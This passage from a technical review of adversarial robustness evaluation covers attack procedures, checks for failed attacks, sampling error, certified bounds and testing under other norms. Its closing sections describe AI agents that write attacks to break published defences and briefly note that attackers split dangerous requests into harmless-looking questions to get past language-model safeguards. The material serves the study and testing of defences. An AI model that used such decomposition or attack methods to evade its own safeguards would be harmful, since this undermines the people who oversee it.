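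Across 18 networks, including the one by Bartoldson and colleagues, more robust networks tended to have fewer directions. Most of the images the networks accepted still looked like noise. People could recognise some of them only in the most robust networks, and only for a few classes. Even the best networks are therefore far from seeing as people do. This finding does not rule out invalid images in the benchmark, because Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and did not ask people to label attacked photographs. It is further evidence that most of the gap would remain without invalid images.

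### Should the budget or the label change?

Because some changes within 8/255 do alter an image's correct label, either the budget or the treatment of the label needs to change.

The simplest option is a smaller budget. It would make fewer images invalid, but it would also make the task easier for every other image. The best networks are already above 80 percent at 2/255, so shrinking the budget could lift accuracy past 80 percent without any improvement in the networks. It would also hide many failures on images that people recognise easily.

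A budget can be large enough for people to notice the change without making the label wrong. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people to identify altered images at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and showed them an 8/255 image as an example of a highly altered one. A person can notice that an image of a horse looks noisy, but the label is wrong only if the horse is no longer recognisable.

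Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the budget and removing images that the attack can make invalid. This would directly address the wrong labels, but their list of 727 images comes from an attack on one network, and attacks on other networks produce different images. If 727 of the ViT-L/2's failures were also invalid, removing them would raise its accuracy from 74.97 to about 80.8 percent, but nobody has reported a similar human study of that network.

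Removing an image can also hide a real failure. AutoAttack stops when it finds one change that fools the network. If that change also misleads people, another change within the budget might fool only the network. The corrected figure of 79.49 percent is therefore probably too high, at least in how it treats the 727 images the raters judged invalid.

A better attack would search only among changes that leave the object recognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues call for such attacks. They found that ordinary PGD sometimes creates invalid training images, such as one labelled "horse" that looked partly like a dog, so better attacks could also improve training. But the attack would need an automatic measure of what people see, and if that measure were a neural network, the attack could fool it too.

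Until such a measure exists, checking the labels of attacked images is a better remedy than lowering the perturbation budget. A smaller budget would change the task for every image in the test set, but the raters found a problem with 7 percent of them.

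## What should an evaluation show before its figure is believed?

A robust accuracy figure is credible if the evaluators can show that their attack finds adversarial examples where they exist. A failed attack proves little by itself, because the attack may be weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a robustness figure because the attack was flawed, without breaking the defence, just as a critic can reject a proof because a step is faulty, without disproving the theorem.

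### A procedure in seven steps

Most of these steps come from a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, before AutoAttack. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item.

1. State the threat model. It determines which attacks count. An ℓ∞ attack does not refute a defence that claims only ℓ2 robustness, although it may show that the defence has limited use. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from the model's answers. Fresh random noise for each image qualifies. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.
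2. Run AutoAttack and report natural accuracy next to the result. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so the figure is comparable with those of other networks, and it exposes many weak defences cheaply.
3. Design an attack on every component that the defence adds. Researchers developed the standard attacks against earlier defences, so a new component may stop those attacks without making the network robust. It helps to remove the parts that are supposed to provide robustness and attack what is left. If the attack still fails, something else is obstructing it. With a randomised defence, the evaluator can fix the random draw, confirm that the attack works, and then restore the randomness.
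4. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can score above 10 percent on CIFAR-10. With no limit at all, the attacker can substitute a picture of another class. Any accuracy that remains means that the attack is missing changes that certainly exist.
5. Double the number of steps and restart from at least ten random points. If accuracy falls, the attack had not finished. Attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 usually converge within 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million.
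6. Compare the result with transferred, gradient-free and random attacks, image by image. An attacker with gradients has more information, so there should be very few images that only the other attacks can break. Averages can hide such images. The best sources for transferred examples are an undefended network that closely resembles the defence and a strong adversarially trained one.
7. Release the weights and code. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences in their 2018 survey as they did evaluating them.

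### Automatic checks on the attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns several of these ideas into automatic checks, each detecting one way a gradient attack can fail.

| Problem | Automatic check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | It is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the faulty component with BPDA |
| The gradient is erratic | The loss varies by 10 percent or more at random points very close to the image | Average over many random draws |
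| The code discards a success | An earlier point in the search fooled the network, but the final one does not | Return the best point found |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps still contribute at least 1 percent of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| The attack targets a poor substitute | The altered image fools the substitute but not the defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
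| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to evaluations of seven defences, most of which other researchers had already broken, and the checks flagged all seven. Once the attacks were repaired, robust accuracy fell from between 32 and 95 percent to between 0 and 9 percent on 100 images. One ensemble had been tested with only ten PGD steps, and its accuracy fell from 48 percent to zero with 100 steps. The checks flagged neither an undefended network nor an adversarially trained one.

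A common programming mistake caused some attacks to discard their successes. In four widely used attack libraries, PGD returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. The mistake affected 23 percent of the images in the original attack on *k-Winners-Take-All*.

The results with an unlimited budget are harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more published networks, using ten images for each. The unlimited attack failed on all ten images for a network by Stutz and colleagues, so that network's measured accuracy of 90 percent at 8/255 is no evidence that it is robust. The attack failed on two to five images for each of the other five networks, which are on RobustBench.

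Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for five of them, because RobustBench lists no attack that lowers any of those five AutoAttack accuracies by 0.1 points or more. An attack can get stuck at very large perturbation budgets and still work well at 8/255, so the unlimited-budget test is most informative when the attack fails on nearly every image.

### Planting an adversarial example

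An attack can pass these checks and still miss adversarial examples that are hard to find. To test for this, Zimmermann and colleagues modify the defended network so that every tested image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then see whether the attack finds one.

1. Choose a test image and draw random points around it, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
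2. Keep the defence unchanged except for its last layer. Replace that layer with one that has only two answers, and train it to distinguish the inner points from those at the limit.
3. Confirm that it gets all of these points right, and skip the image if it does not. Every point at the limit is now an allowed change that alters the answer.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network. Success is possible on every image, so a low success rate means that the attack is too weak.

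The test also includes about as many random changes as the attack has steps. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the planted examples are too easy to find and the test is uninformative.

Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on at least 95 percent of the modified networks. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 fell short. In one of these, which had reported 60.15 percent robust accuracy, the attack succeeded on only 4 percent because a coding error let the network's normalisation layers change during the attack. After they fixed the error and increased the attack from 20 to 75 steps, the attack succeeded every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1 percent or less.

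The test can also be wrong. Two flawed evaluations passed it. One directed the attack away from the network's predicted label rather than the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot detect this flaw because the modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they were strong enough to break the defence. All 13 defences turned out to be weak, so the experiment does not show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation.

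### How large is the sampling error?

Even with a perfect attack, a test set is only a sample of the images that a classifier could meet. If the true robust accuracy is p and the test set has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( p · (1 − p) / n )

An accuracy of 73.71 percent on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.44 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 72.8 to 74.6 percent. At 62 percent on the 5,000 images of the ImageNet benchmark, the standard error is 0.69 points.

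The next table shows how high a measured accuracy must be before sampling error is unlikely to explain why it exceeds 80 percent. The table uses a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

| Test images | Standard error at 80 percent (points) | Accuracy needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 86.6 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 82.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.57 | 80.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 80.7 |

Comparing two networks takes more care. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 scores 74.97 percent, 1.26 points higher than the leaderboard's best figure. If the two networks had been tested on different images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.62 points, and the lead would be only about two standard errors.

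But the networks were tested on the same 10,000 images, many of which are probably easy for both or hard for both. Only the images that exactly one network gets right help decide which is better. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. A lead of 126 images then means the ViT-L/2 was right on 563 and the WideResNet on 437. If the two were equally good, each would be right on about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the lead would be four standard errors. With 2,000 such images, it would be 2.8 standard errors.

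The paired comparison is therefore more sensitive, but it requires each network's result on every image, so evaluators should publish these results along with the totals. On ImageNet, the two best listed networks differ by six images. Even if they disagreed on only 100, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about ten, so the six-image gap does not show which is more robust.

Sampling error does not include the variation between training runs. If the two networks vary as much as the smaller WideResNet that Wang and colleagues trained five times, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 0.17 points, far less than 1.26. A weak attack can cause a much larger error than either, and testing more images does not correct it.

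### What does a proof add?

Certified accuracy, the lower bound on robust accuracy, comes from proofs instead of attacks. We can prove that an image is robust by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a feature is the difference between two pixel values, 0.6 and 0.4. If each can change by 0.03, the feature must lie between 0.14 and 0.26. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each class's score. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change can alter the label.

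The ranges are often too wide because the method treats related quantities as if they varied independently. If a feature's range is 0.12 wide and a later layer subtracts the feature from itself, the result is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.12 to 0.12. The excess grows from layer to layer, so the proof often fails for images that are in fact robust. Croce and colleagues note that certified accuracy can be far below actual robust accuracy, especially if the developers did not train the network for certification.

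The two bounds can be very close. For the one certified network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020), they are 32.24 and 32.64 percent, so only 40 of the 10,000 images are undecided.

This precision comes with much lower accuracy. The certified network's natural accuracy is 49 points below that of the best network on the list, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 41 points lower. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues still described certified defences as less robust than adversarial training.

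Computation is another obstacle. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a software framework for robustness testing, offers exact verification only for networks with fewer than a million parameters, but the leading WideResNet has about 365 million.

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the predicted labels. If the winning label has a probability p on such copies, no change with an ℓ2 length below

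σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5, covering that length requires p to be at least 0.99975.

Talluri's framework uses up to 1,000 noisy copies of each image. If all 1,000 get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, which covers a length of only 1.23. Covering 1.74 would take about 27,500 copies, all with the same label. The noise would also have a standard deviation of half the full pixel range, which makes the images much harder to classify.

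A proof covers only the images that someone has checked, as Carlini and colleagues point out. It also relies on correct software, and Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established verification programs.

### Other budgets and other norms

An evaluation should report the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, not just the value at 8/255. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change to each image can produce this curve in one run. Suppose the smallest changes for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12 levels out of 255. Accuracy is then 75 percent at 4/255, 50 percent at 8/255 and zero at 12/255. The curve can also reveal errors in the evaluation. If it rises anywhere, something is wrong, because a larger perturbation budget can never increase robust accuracy.

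Robustness to attacks in one norm also transfers poorly to other norms. For example, the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 did much worse under ℓ2 attacks than its ℓ2-trained counterpart.

Talluri compared ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks under several norms, including ℓ1, which limits the sum of all the changes. Their average accuracy across norms was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their accuracy under the worst norm, usually ℓ1, was 23.5 points below it. An ℓ1 budget of 10 lets an attacker switch ten colour values from one extreme to the other. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a total change of about 96, but each colour value can change by at most 8/255, so ℓ∞ training does not prepare a network for large changes to a few values.

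The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Talluri's abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, but the results section gives that gap as 11.2 points. The paper also reports 71.07 percent robust accuracy for a network that RobustBench lists at 63.35 percent. The size of the drop also depends on which ℓ1 budget the evaluator pairs with the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and there is no natural way to convert one budget into the other.

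A larger 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which Talluri summarises, tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case over all of these, the networks did worse than random guessing. This test is much harsher than the standard one, but it shows how little we can learn about general robustness from testing under a single norm.

The choice of norm can change which objects are vulnerable. Croce and colleagues found that accuracy on deer fell sharply under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend that developers who claim general robustness also test their classifiers on rotated, shifted, corrupted and noisy images. Developers should not train on these changes, because the test would then no longer measure robustness to unfamiliar changes.

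### AI agents as attackers

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, and published defences far outnumber re-evaluations. AI agents could do some of this work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested language models on 51 implementations of published defences and on 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. They could get the code to run for only 46 of 211 suitable papers with public code, which is a strong argument for releasing complete, working code.

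*AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent the defence's code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. The agent succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its natural accuracy. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, covers the two Sonnet models, and the later conference version adds the last two rows.

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken (%) | Published defences broken (%) |
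|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

Many attempts failed before any real attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences into a usable form and computed gradients for 22. Its single-step attack succeeded on 13 and its PGD attack on 11. No model in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right remedy. Finding one is the hardest part of an adaptive attack and the part where researchers most need help.

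The scores also need careful interpretation. Some of the defences may really be robust, in which case a score of 100 percent is impossible, and the success criterion ignores small corrections. For example, the attack that removed MeanSparse from first place on CIFAR-10 would count as a failure.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Developers could run such an agent on a new image defence before publishing it. A successful attack would refute the claimed accuracy, but a failed one would be weak evidence for it unless the same agent had broken similar defences.

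### Is evaluation getting harder?

Rando and colleagues argue that robustness has become harder to evaluate because research has moved from image classifiers to language models. With an image classifier, the evaluator knows the correct label and which changes to the image are allowed, can use gradients, and can test a fixed set of weights. For a language model, "harmful" output has no formal definition and attackers can write anything they like. Gradients are less useful because text consists of discrete symbols, and companies can change a model without notice.

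Rando and colleagues use image benchmarks as an example of a well-defined problem that researchers can measure properly but still have not solved after a decade. Their argument does not imply that these benchmarks have become less reliable. They see little hope for progress on vaguer problems if researchers struggle to make progress on well-defined ones.

One reply that Rando and colleagues consider is that researchers have stopped studying toy problems and begun to tackle real ones. Another is that language models may have the easier task, because they only need to withhold certain answers in every context, while an image classifier has to recognise guacamole when it is present and never mistake a cat for it. Rando and colleagues respond that attackers can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to verify that a model never gives the answer.

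Some researchers also say that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but doubt that worst-case security has improved much. They also claim that human experts find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do. This may be the first part of their argument to become outdated, because the agents in *Claudini* quickly improved on existing algorithms. Better automated methods would make strong attacks easier to find, but evaluators would still have to agree on which answers are harmful.
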